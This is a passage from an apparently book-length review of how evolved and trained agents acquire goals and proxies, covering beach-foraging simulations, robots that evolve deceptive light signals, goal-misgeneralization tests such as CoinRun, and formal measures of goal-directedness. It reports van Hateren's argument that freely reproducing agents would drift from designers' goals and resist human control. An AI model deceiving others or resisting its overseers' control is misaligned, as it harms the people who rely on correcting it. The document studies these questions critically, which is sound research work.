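An agent with no reward signal can't discover that an old habit no longer helps it. If the sea dries up, the agent will keep walking to where the shore was, and only its descendants can lose the habit.

### Foraging on a beach

Bejjani, Pratt and colleagues studied this process in grid worlds of up to 1,024 × 1,024 squares, with populations of more than 60,000. Their agents need water, energy and biomass, the material of their bodies. Every action uses energy and water. To reproduce, an agent must collect enough extra biomass to give to its offspring. The total biomass stays constant, and energy slowly grows on free biomass. An agent loses health when it runs short of a resource, and dies of old age if nothing else kills it first. A dead agent's resources drop onto its square, where others can eat them.

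Each controller is a neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights and no memory. Every agent senses its own age, health and stores, and the resources on its own square. The researchers could also give agents a compass and sight of the 7 × 7 squares around them. An offspring gets a copy of its single parent's weights, with random noise (standard deviation 0.03) added to each. An agent's sense of its own energy affects only its next action and never changes the weights, so it isn't a reward signal.

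One map is a beach with sea on one side and dry land on the other. Agents that start on land soon die of thirst, while those in the sea multiply. Some of the sea agents wander ashore, cannot find their way back and die, which moves their biomass from the sea to the land. In one run without compasses, this nearly doubled the free biomass on land by step 50,000, and the sea could no longer support a large population. The last agent died around step 185,000.

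A run with compasses began the same way. Then, at around step 150,000, some agents started to walk inland to eat and back to the sea to drink, which the researchers call mining. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end of the run at 2 million steps. The researchers counted mining as a fall of at least 10 per cent in the free biomass on land from its highest level. They ran each set-up four times:

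| World size (squares) | With compass: mined | With compass: died out | No compass: mined | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Four runs are too few to estimate rates reliably, so the researchers also analysed 192 runs at two of these sizes. Populations in the 512 × 512 worlds died out at about one twenty-fifth of the rate in the 128 × 128 worlds, and began mining at about six times the rate. A compass raised the rate of mining about 35-fold (95 per cent confidence interval 14 to 89), so it clearly helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

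It is less clear why larger worlds do better. The researchers compared 4 runs at 512 × 512 with 16 at 256 × 256 and 64 at 128 × 128, so each group covered the same total area. Mining appeared in all 4 of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones, but it was unreliable in the smallest, many of which died out. The researchers conclude that a large world does not behave like the average of many small ones. But a large world may do better just because it has more chances. If each small patch had an even chance of producing miners, sixteen patches side by side would almost certainly produce some, and their descendants could spread to the rest. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, that a larger population is also less likely to die out from an early accident, so useful behaviour has more time to become established.

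These worlds are also harder to replay than the small programs that Ferguson and Ofria restarted from saved ancestors. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow over many steps. As a result, two runs with the same random seed can end differently.

### What the miners were heading for

A miner on its way back to the sea can't remember having been inland, because its controller has no memory. Its stores of biomass and water probably serve as a substitute. Selection could link having plenty of biomass and little water to one compass direction, and the reverse to another.

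If so, the miners may be following a direction instead of seeking water. Results from other maps fit this. With a compass, mining evolved in all four runs on the island map and all four on the isthmus map, but in only three on the channel map and two on the lake map. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that the island and isthmus are easier because walking straight east or west always leads to water there. No such simple rule works on the channel and lake maps.

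"Walk west when dry" would then be a proxy for "return to the sea", much as the lamp was for the charger. Putting a frozen population of miners on a mirror-image beach would distinguish the two, because agents that follow the compass would walk further inland and die of thirst. The researchers did not run this test. They measured mining by the biomass on land across the whole map, which can't show what any single agent is heading for.

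### Sight and fighting

In another map, an ocean, agents could attack, which killed every agent in the 3 × 3 squares in front of them. Bejjani and colleagues compared sighted agents with blind ones that had only a compass and a sense of the resources on their own square. The figures are averages over four runs:

| World size | Agents | Population | Time spent eating | Time spent attacking | Kills per attack |
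|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | Sighted | 63,198 | 50% | 1.5% | 0.73 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | Blind | 22,788 | 39% | 6.5% | 0.24 |
| 512 × 512 | Sighted | 16,345 | 53% | 1.5% | 0.75 |
| 512 × 512 | Blind | 7,323 | 40% | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| 256 × 256 | Sighted | 4,213 | 54% | 1.4% | 0.76 |
| 256 × 256 | Blind | 2,473 | 44% | 2.1% | 0.69 |
| 128 × 128 | Sighted | 1,092 | 54% | 1.1% | 0.78 |
| 128 × 128 | Blind | 848 | 45% | 14.8% | 0.85 |

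The figure of 14.8 per cent comes almost entirely from one population that was dying out. In the other three runs, blind agents attacked about 1 per cent of the time.

Sighted agents moved less and ate more than blind agents, and their populations varied much less between runs. At 512 × 512, average populations ranged from 16,200 to 16,560 across the four sighted runs and from 5,448 to 10,354 across the blind runs.

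The evidence for hunting is weaker than the evidence for foraging by sight. Sighted agents rarely attacked, but about three in four of their attacks killed something, which suggests that they waited until another agent was in range. But blind agents in small worlds did about as well, and in two runs they averaged more than one kill per attack. The researchers looked at the simulations and found that high kill rates among blind agents sometimes came from dense clusters, where almost any attack hits another agent. The counts also don't show whether the agents killed to eat their victims or just benefited from having fewer rivals.

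In separate runs, the researchers halved the damage an attack did, so that a healthy agent could survive one. Agents that evolved under this rule attacked much less often, and their populations grew larger. Agents that spent their time attacking left fewer offspring, so the behaviour could decline without any agent working out that it had become less worthwhile.

### Robots that signal about food

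Selection can also shape what agents reveal to one another. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues evolved simulated robots that could switch on a blue light. An experimenter's score determined which robots reproduced, but the robots never received the score and did not learn.

Ten robots at a time searched a 3 × 3 metre arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which was a different colour for each. A robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost a point for the same time at the poison. Robots could also emit blue light without losing points, but the light could attract competitors, and only eight robots fitted around the food.

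The researchers varied two conditions. The ten robots in a colony were either genetically identical or unrelated, and the parents of the next generation were either the best 20 per cent of individuals or robots from the best 20 per cent of colonies. Each of the four combinations ran 20 times for 500 generations. As a comparison, the researchers evolved colonies with the blue lights disabled:

| Colony members | Selection of | Signals that evolved | Colony performance compared with no lights |
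|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Colonies | Light near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 | Higher |
| Identical | Individuals | Light near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Light near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Light away from food in all 20 runs | Lower |

A robot that guides its clones to food helps copies of its own genes, even if it gets less to eat. When selection acts on whole colonies, guiding others to food also raises the colony's score, on which the robot's own chance of reproducing depends. Neither benefit exists when unrelated robots compete as individuals, so a robot that signals the food only attracts competitors for it. The review *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes a similar pattern, in which a swarm does better on its designer's objective when each robot's interest matches the group's.

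Some colonies evolved signals that were informative but not the best available. Among colonies of identical robots under colony selection, those that signalled food scored 259.6 on average and those that signalled poison scored 197.0, yet none switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. The first step towards the better system lowers the score, because when robots avoid blue light, a mutant that emits it near food drives its companions away.

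The misleading signals probably evolved in two stages. At first, all robots flashed at random. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so more blue light came from there and approaching the light became a good way to find food. Once robots were attracted to the light, a robot that lit up far from the food could draw competitors away. In 17 of the 20 runs, robots were still attracted to blue light at the end, although the attraction had weakened over the last 200 generations.

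Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed this process more closely with unrelated robots under individual selection. They measured how well blue light indicated the direction of the food. At each moment before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view by the amount of blue light and noted the rank of the quarter that contained the food. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares of time for each rank, the information in the light is

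*I* = (ln 4 − *H*) / ln 4, with *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

*I* is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if the quarter containing the food always has the same brightness rank. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. *I* would have the same value if the food were in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent of the time, so the light was a useful but unreliable guide to the food's location.

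The robots then began to keep their lights off near the food. Information fell steeply until about generation 46, and after generation 52 robots were much less likely to shine near food than near poison or elsewhere. Information stayed higher in a comparison where the researchers forced robots to flash at random. Those robots' attraction to blue light averaged 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.06 when signalling could evolve.

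The population never completely stopped signalling near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half the time. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so shining near the food attracted fewer rivals and selection against it weakened. Mutation could then keep restoring the behaviour. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through the experiment, signalling near food fell by a third. The light did not become less informative, because more robots now managed to stay at the food and their remaining flashes still showed where it was.

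This kind of research doesn't require the experimenter to score the agents. *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* describes a world in which robots breed when they come close together and each birth causes a randomly chosen robot to die, so lineages that reproduce too slowly disappear.

### Whether the robots deceive

Floreano and colleagues call the misleading signals deceptive. In the later paper, Mitri and colleagues describe the robots as concealing or suppressing information, while National Geographic titled its article on that study *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. The disagreement is partly about what the robots did and partly about what deception requires.

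On a functional definition, a signal is deceptive if it triggers a response that usually helps the receiver but in this case harms the receiver and benefits the sender, and if selection maintains the signal for that reason. The sender doesn't need to intend to deceive. The unrelated robots in the 2007 study fit this definition fairly well. They approached blue light because it had been associated with food, lights far from the food could mislead them, and their colonies did worse than colonies without lights. The least certain claim is that the signal spread because it misled rivals, which the researchers inferred from the final behaviour and from an experiment with random flashing.

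The 2009 robots mainly concealed food by turning their lights off when they were at it, which removed a true cue without supplying a false one. They also shone their lights elsewhere, which could mislead a rival, but light still indicated food often enough for robots to remain weakly attracted to it.

If the signalling is intentional, the sender must represent an aim, such as keeping a rival away from the food, and choose its signal because it expects the signal to achieve that aim. The 2007 controllers have little capacity for this. Each has ten inputs connected directly to three outputs by 30 weights, and the blue light comes on whenever the weighted sum for its output is above zero. Suppose the weight from red light ahead is 0.5, the weight from the food sensor is −0.9, and the other inputs are zero. A robot that sees bright red light from a distance gets a sum of 0.5 and turns its blue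 light on. At the food, the sum is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the light goes off. This calculation is enough to produce the behaviour, and it doesn't involve predicting how another robot will react.

The two interpretations predict different behaviour if a population that has stopped evolving meets new rivals that avoid blue light. A robot that aims to keep rivals away, and can notice how they react, should start to shine at the food. A robot with only the evolved rule should stay dark there. Neither team ran this test, but the 2007 robots could not have switched, because their wiring always produces the same light from the same sensor readings. A robot that did switch would not necessarily have an intention, because selection could have given it a separate rule for each kind of rival if its ancestors had lived among both.

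### Van Hateren's argument about sub-goals

The signalling robots could reproduce only by scoring well on a measure their designers had chosen. J. H. van Hateren, a researcher at the University of Groningen, argues that agents that reproduce freely would acquire sub-goals that serve their own reproduction, whatever their designers wanted.

*Active causation and the origin of meaning* (2013) accepts that ordinary Darwinian evolution produces only "as if" goals. By that standard, the miners on the beach have no genuine goals. To get genuine ones, the paper adds an internal estimate of the organism's own fitness, meaning its expected rate of reproduction at that moment. The organism or its offspring change more when the estimate is low and less when it is high. Some cells do something similar by mutating faster under stress.

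Although each change is random, lineages spend more time in types with high estimated fitness. Suppose a lineage has a 10 per cent chance per generation of leaving a type with high estimated fitness and a 70 per cent chance of leaving one with low estimated fitness. When it leaves, it is equally likely to move to any other type. It stays with a high-fitness type for ten generations on average and with a low-fitness type for about 1.4. Over time, it therefore spends seven times as long in each high-fitness type as in each low-fitness type, even before natural selection removes any agents.

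Van Hateren tested whether a mutation rate that depends on estimated fitness could evolve. His simulated organisms had one heritable number, and their fitness fell as the environment moved away from it. In each of 100 simulations, a population with this variable rate competed with one whose rate was fixed. Over hundreds of lifetimes, the variable-rate population gradually replaced the fixed-rate one.

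Van Hateren applied the theory to artificial agents in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (2015), where he treats a high fitness estimate as an agent's ultimate goal and its other goals as serving that one. An experimenter can evolve fast robots by letting the fast ones reproduce. If the robots reproduced freely, speed would be only a sub-goal, and they could drop it when something else produced more offspring. A designer could try to build in speed as the ultimate goal, but that goal would be part of the agent and would change along with the rest of it. Selection would then favour variants whose goal was closer to reproduction. He expects this to happen faster in more intelligent agents, because intelligence requires being able to keep changing sub-goals. *Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (2015) likewise describes fitness as the only goal that would be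 stable over evolutionary time.

Van Hateren expects conflict because the agents' reproduction need not serve human purposes, and he sees compelling reasons not to build such agents. He allows that people might avoid conflict by protecting the built-in goal from change, though he doubts this would work, or by controlling the agents' reproduction, as farmers do with livestock. He thinks agents capable of symbolic reasoning would resist such control.

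The argument depends on selection keeping the internal estimate close to actual fitness. The simulation let organisms estimate their fitness as accurately as they needed, although van Hateren reports similar results with somewhat inaccurate estimates. Other experiments give reasons for doubt. Batali and Grundy's motivation systems evolved distortions that improved behaviour, and the evaluation genes in Ackley and Littman's population decayed once good instincts shielded them from selection. These experiments don't refute van Hateren directly, because their evaluations guided learning or the choice of actions, while his estimate controls how much an organism changes. But they show that an internal evaluation can be useful without being accurate, and that selection can stop maintaining it.

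The claim that organisms have such an estimate is also a conjecture. A cell that mutates faster when it is short of nutrients is responding to one sign of trouble, which is far from having an overall estimate that governs every sub-goal. Even if the estimate exists, a quantity that only controls the amount of random change may not deserve to be called a goal. *Biological agency* criticises a broader school of thought which holds that natural selection can't explain the agency of organisms. That criticism largely does not apply to van Hateren's account, which derives agency from natural selection.

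A more modest version of his argument does not require agents to have an internal estimate of fitness. If agents reproduce freely, selection favours whatever leaves more copies, so a behaviour that a designer wanted will tend to disappear if it reduces reproduction. Researchers could test this by evolving robots with a score for speed, then removing the score and letting the robots breed whenever they have enough energy. If speed declined in populations with no internal estimate of fitness, ordinary selection would be enough to explain the loss of the designer's goal.

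## How to find out which goal an agent is pursuing

The miners on the beach may have been seeking water or just walking west whenever they were dry. Both rules produce the same journeys on that map, so watching the miners for longer would not reveal which one they followed.

Good performance in one environment usually leaves many possible goals open. Shah and colleagues show this with an imaginary program that learns a traveller's taste in flights from her past choices. It scores each flight as

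score = *c* × cost + *s* × stops + *n* × night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it books the flight with the highest score. The traveller, Alice, has twice chosen a non-stop night flight. The first cost 7 units, and she turned down a one-stop night flight for 4 and a one-stop day flight for 8. The second cost 8, and she turned down a one-stop night flight for 5 and a one-stop day flight for 7. Her choices fit any weights that satisfy

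*s* ≤ 3*c*, *s* ≤ *n* − *c* and *s* ≤ *n* + *c*

Alice's real weights are *c* = −1, *s* = −5 and *n* = −3, so she dislikes cost, stops and night flights. But the weights *c* = 1, *s* = −5 and *n* = 2 explain the same choices, and a program that learned them would seek out expensive night flights. A strong dislike of stops is enough to explain both choices, so we learn little from them about the other two weights. Similarly, the lamp-and-hum track constrains only the sum of a cart's two weights, so different pairs of weights can fit the same behaviour.

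### The cue-conflict test

A cue-conflict test, such as moving the lamp away from the charger, removes some of this freedom. For the carts, the full procedure would be:

1. Choose the intended outcome (the charger) and a proxy that always accompanied it (the lamp).
2. Freeze the population and switch off any learning.
3. Run the carts from new starting points with the lamp still over the charger, to check that they can still steer.
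4. Move the lamp away from the charger, change nothing else, and allow enough time to reach either. The hum cart needs 15 seconds here instead of ten, because the lamp slows it down.
5. Swap the two sides and repeat, in case a cart simply tends to go right.
6. Count how often each cart reaches each place, and compare this with how often it would get there by accident.

| | Reaches the lamp | Does not reach the lamp |
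|---|---|---|
| **Reaches the charger** | Unclear: the cart visits both, or the test did not separate them | Fits the intended goal |
| **Does not reach the charger** | Fits the proxy goal | Usually a capability failure |

An agent can end up in the bottom right cell even if its motor and sensors work perfectly. A cart with the weights (0.3, 0.3) gets the maximum score on the original track, but when it is halfway between a lamp on the right and a charger on the left, its velocity is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so it stays where it is. It has no rule for choosing between the cues. An agent could also end up in this cell because it is pursuing a third outcome that nobody thought to measure.

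The other cells are also inconclusive. A cart that reaches the charger may be following the hum, which the test left in place. A test can rule out a candidate goal only if that goal would lead to different behaviour from the others in that test.

### CoinRun and the coloured spheres

The two best-known tests of this kind were formally published in 2022, and both used agents trained by reinforcement learning. One is the coin experiment mentioned earlier, which used the simple video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then put it in random places. The agents still got through the levels, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

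An agent that runs to the end of the level will often hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often it would touch an invisible coin. A later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a result that would look like partial success without such a baseline. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent may have gained the difference just by being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

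The end of a level also has a wall, which the agent might have been aiming for. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, so "move right" describes its behavioural goal better than "go to the wall".

These agents have an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to them. Someone who looked only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Reading an agent's internal evaluation therefore cannot replace testing its behaviour, even when that evaluation helped to train the behaviour.

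Shah and colleagues used an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. During training it often had an expert partner that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and kept receiving penalties, although it could observe its own rewards. In a separate test, they flipped the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. The first result belongs in the proxy cell of the table, and the second is a capability failure.

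### Later tests

Both teams reduced the CoinRun error by varying the training levels. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of levels. In Shah and colleagues' replication, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it wherever it was placed.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) examines how rare such levels can be before an agent learns the proxy instead. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of training levels separates the proxy from the goal, an agent that pursues only the proxy loses at most α on average. Training that stops once an agent is within ε of the best possible average can therefore leave this agent uncorrected whenever α ≤ ε. In the cart trials, if the lamp hung on the wrong side one time in 100, the light cart would average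 5.88 metres and the hum cart 5.98. Selection based on the exact averages would favour the hum cart, but a little random variation in the trials could easily hide the difference.

In two of the three maze games, ordinary training produced the proxy goal until about 10 per cent of levels separated it from the intended one. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. Another method trained the agent on levels chosen for high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. The most advanced version of this method produced the intended goal even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals at the start, but it calculated the best possible score directly, which is rarely feasible outside a small game. When it used an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game.

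These tests compare one goal with one proxy. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, compared many possible targets at once. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze, with one or two rounds of training. Then they gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and ran each pair 100 times. To check whether the choices were coherent, they gave every object a score and predicted

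P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For example, if three objects score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73 per cent of the time and over the third 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. This is good evidence that the agents had stable preferences among objects they had never had to choose between.

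A preference from the first round of training often survived the second, even when it no longer earned any reward. Brown and Young also found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Seemingly unimportant details of the set-up can therefore affect which proxy an agent adopts. Brown and Young trained only one agent on each sequence of tasks, so they can't say how much a preference would vary if they repeated the training.

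### Evolved controllers in a Petri dish

Researchers have run far fewer such tests on agents that evolve without a reward. The most detailed are in *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint. Simulated bodies move around a virtual Petri dish with two sources, one of which holds food. Each source gives off a field that a body can sense at short range. A third, longer-range field surrounds the source's estimated position. A simple guidance command pushes the body weakly towards that estimate, and an evolved controller adds its own push.

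Each controller has a clock that runs down twenty times more slowly when its body is near food. When the clock runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller replaces it in the same body, which keeps its position and momentum. Controllers that keep their bodies near food last longer and so leave more copies. They cannot sense their own clocks and receive no reward or score.

Shkolnikov ran each condition with 2,048 parallel lineages and three random seeds, for 100 controller lifetimes. Any change to the world came at lifetime 50. The outcome measure was occupancy, the share of time that the population's bodies spent in the region near food, averaged over the last twenty lifetimes.

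In World 1, the estimate is up to date enough for the guidance command to bring the body close to the food. Evolution added a nearly constant backward push. This keeps the body too slow for its heading to update, so the push always points the same way across the dish. The body then settles just inside the food region. A constant push that uses no sensors achieves the same gain. A steering controller that Shkolnikov built by hand did better, but evolution did not produce it.

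In World 1, the guidance command tracks the moving food and the body stays near it, which looks like food-seeking. The controller would push backwards whether or not there was any food. "Stay near food" may therefore describe what the body does under the command and the controller together, but it does not describe the controller. When machinery other than the controller also affects a robot's movements, an experimenter has to specify which part of the system she is attributing the goal to.

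Shkolnikov redesigned the second world so that this trick would not be enough. The food moves while the estimate goes stale. The controller here is a linear rule with twenty parameters, which can combine sensor readings but has no capacity for general reasoning. The best constant push reaches an occupancy of 0.405 in this world, and the hand-built steering controller reaches 0.674. The evolved populations beat both:

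| Condition | Occupancy in the three runs |
|---|---|
| World 2, evolved controllers | 0.684, 0.740, 0.856 |
| World 3, food sensor reversed, frozen | Below 0.01 |
| World 3, food sensor reversed, still adapting | Above 0.405 in all three |
| Food moved to the other source, frozen | 0.433, 0.173, 0.198 |
| Food moved to the other source, still adapting | 0.802, 0.540, 0.715 |

When Shkolnikov removed the signal that gives the direction of the food, performance in World 2 fell sharply, so the controllers depended on it. This doesn't show whether their goal was to reach food or to reach whatever gives off the signal, because both were in the same place and an agent with either goal would get lost without the signal.

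World 3 swaps left and right in that signal without changing the food. Frozen controllers then spent less than 1 per cent of their time near food. Before any evolution, the controllers in World 2 spent 3.4 per cent of their time there, so the frozen ones were probably steering away from food rather than wandering. But it would be odd to say that they now had the goal of avoiding food, because a person who wanted to reach the food would also go the wrong way if her compass were reversed and she couldn't tell.

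Shah and colleagues also flipped their agent's view, and its behaviour broke down. A linear controller responds to a reversed signal with a reversed turn, but a complex network may not respond coherently. Reversing a sensor therefore shows how an agent turns readings into movement, but it is a poor way to identify the agent's goal, because it gives the agent false information instead of a choice between two outcomes.

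Moving the food to the other source comes much closer to a cue-conflict test. All the sensors still work, but the field that used to mark food now surrounds an empty source. The frozen populations did worse than the adapting ones, which would be expected if they were still drawn to the old source. Confirming this would also require knowing how much time they spent there. The published occupancies count only time at the new food, so a population that stayed near the old source could have the same figure as one that drifted around the dish. The frozen population that reached 0.433 also needs explaining, because following only the old signal should rarely bring a body to the new food. Its controllers may have responded to both sources, or the guidance command may have helped.

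### Frozen and adapting populations

The adapting populations recovered from the sensor reversal through selection. Controllers with the new sign on the food-signal weight left more copies than those with the old sign, so the typical weight changed sign as new controllers replaced old ones. No individual controller worked out what had changed, although to someone who watched only the bodies, they would seem to get confused, work out the problem and go back to the food.

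The same caution applies to the moved food. The adapting bodies went to the new source, but selection alone would produce this result even if every controller only followed a particular signal, so it doesn't show that food had been their goal all along. Shkolnikov therefore attributes agency to the population and its bodies as a continuing process, not to any single controller.

Three runs are very few, but the worst adapting population still spent more time at the moved food than the best frozen one (0.540 against 0.433). If freezing made no difference, a separation this complete would occur by chance about one time in 20. The 2,048 lineages in each run add little statistical strength because they share a world and a random starting point. The results also depended on how mutation worked. In one version of World 3 with a fixed mutation size, the three populations recovered to 0.442, 0.531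 and only 0.048, and in another, all three stayed near zero. Shkolnikov presents the experiment as showing that such adaptation can happen, not how often it does. Shkolnikov also proposes adding a drive of this kind to AI systems that use language models, which the experiment did not test.

### Looking inside a small controller

We can sometimes identify a proxy by disconnecting a sensor, without changing the world. If we disconnect the light cart's light sensor on its original track, where the lamp is at the charger, the cart's velocity changes from 0.6 metres per second towards the charger to 0.1 away from it. If we disconnect the microphone instead, the cart speeds up to 0.7, so it must have been steering by the lamp. In a larger network, disconnecting a sensor may produce a pattern of activity that never occurred during evolution, and the agent may fail for that reason alone.

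By this method, an agent "has" a goal only in the sense that its success depends on a certain cue. This is a weak sense of having a goal, because it also applies to a doorbell, which depends on its button to ring.

For very small networks, a researcher can even work out everything the agent could do. Randall Beer, a pioneer of this approach, treats an evolved network, its body and its surroundings as one dynamical system, a set of quantities whose present values determine how they will change. In his best-known experiments, agents catch circular objects that fall towards them and avoid diamond-shaped ones. Beer looks for the system's attractors, which are states it returns to after a small disturbance, and for the set of starting points that lead to each one.

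A cart has no internal state, so its position is the only quantity that changes. With the lamp at +6 metres and the charger at −6, the velocities are:

| Cart | Left of the charger | Between the two | Right of the lamp | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light cart (0.7, −0.1) | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.6 | At the lamp |
| Hum cart (0.1, 0.5) | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 | At the charger |
| Equal cart (0.3, 0.3) | +0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | Anywhere between them |

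The table covers every starting point, including those no test used. It also shows why the equal cart stops. For an agent with memory, each neuron's activity adds another quantity to track, so a complete analysis soon becomes impractical.

On this view, a goal is an attractor of the whole system. This matches the everyday idea that an agent keeps returning to its aim when something pushes it off course, but the criterion is too broad by itself, because a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom. In Shkolnikov's World 1, the guidance, the physics and the backward push together made the body settle near food, so the attractor is not a property of the controller alone.

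### Formal measures of goal-directedness

Langosco and colleagues used a measure called "agents and devices", from earlier work by Orseau and colleagues, to separate a wrong goal from a breakdown. It compares two explanations of the path that an agent took. Under the first, the agent was heading for some goal, with occasional random moves. Under the second, it was a device that applies a fixed rule to what it observes. If *A* and *D* are the negative logarithms of the path's probability under the two explanations, and both were equally likely at the start, then

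P(agent | path) = 1 / (1 + e^(*A* − *D*))

They tried this on four kinds of path in a grid of 20 × 20 squares. The paths came from rules written to imitate each kind of behaviour, not from trained agents:

| Behaviour | *A* | *D* | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random until it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
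| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

As intended, the measure classified pursuit of the wrong goal as goal-directed and the breakdown as not goal-directed. But the result depends on which devices are included as alternatives. The devices here could observe only the type of square in front of them, so none could represent a rule like "walk west when dry". The beach miners' walk might therefore count as goal-directed, but if we included devices with a compass, the miners might count as devices instead.

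*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes another measure, which scores how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some degree of reliability, than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose the light cart only has to choose left or right. On the original track, assuming that its goal is the lamp predicts every choice, and so does assuming that its goal is the charger, while a random guess would be right half the time. The gain is ln 2, or about 0.69 per choice, for both goals. If the lamp hangs on the side away from the charger in half the trials and the cart still follows it, the gain for the lamp stays at 0.69, while the gain for the charger falls to zero. The measure adds precision, but it can separate two goals only if the data include trials in which they predict different choices.

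Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, set a different condition. They count a system as an agent if it would choose its actions differently when those actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but the ground is icy, and it ends up where it intended only 75 per cent of the time. There is a 90 per cent chance that the cheese is on the right, and otherwise it is on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

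right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

These numbers would swap if the cheese were usually on the left instead, or if the ice sent the mouse the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. A mouse that could learn about either change would be an agent with the goal of getting cheese if it then chose left, but not if it still went right, however much cheese it had eaten before.

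By this standard, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they hold that a reinforcement learning policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent by itself, but is one when taken together with its training.

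Shkolnikov's frozen controllers would therefore not count as agents, while the adapting populations would, because they changed their controllers when the food moved. The definition works well for identifying the goal of a selection process, but a frozen agent can still do harm by competently heading for the wrong place. If we separated the lamp from the charger and let evolution continue, the carts would adapt until they went to the charger. We would attribute to the whole process the goal that its fitness measure specifies, but the frozen light cart would still drive to the lamp.

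## How bodies and varied conditions affect performance in new settings

The frozen light cart drives to the lamp partly because of how its body is built. If we fit its light sensor back to front, the sensor reads −1 when the lamp is on the right. With the lamp and the charger both on the right, the same controller, (0.7, −0.1), then gives a velocity of 0.7 × (−1) + (−0.1) × 1 = −0.8, and the cart drives away from both. A weight of 0.7 makes the cart approach light only if the sensor faces the right way, so the behavioural goal depends on both the controller and the body.

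Roboticists have mostly studied bodies to find out whether a skill such as walking still works when the body, the ground or the task changes.

### How body and controller share the work

A well-shaped body can do work that a controller would otherwise have to do. Roboticists call this morphological computation. The classic example is the passive dynamic walker, a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a gentle slope with no controller. Nothing in it represents walking or the bottom of the slope. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in the survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* that such machines manage few behaviours and only under narrow conditions, while more versatile bodies often need more sophisticated controllers. They add that even a minor change to a body can make a learned controller useless.

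A robot's score doesn't show how body and controller divide the work. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Reward*, proposes replacing the controller with a much simpler one and recording how well the robot still performs. The measure is

*S*(*B*; *C*, *E*, *T*, *Q*) = max 𝔼[*R*(*B*, *u*; *E*, *T*)] over controllers *u* in *C*, within budget *Q*

*B* is the body, *C* the set of allowed controllers, *E* the environment, *T* the task and *R* the reward. *Q* is the search budget, which limits how many controllers the search can try.

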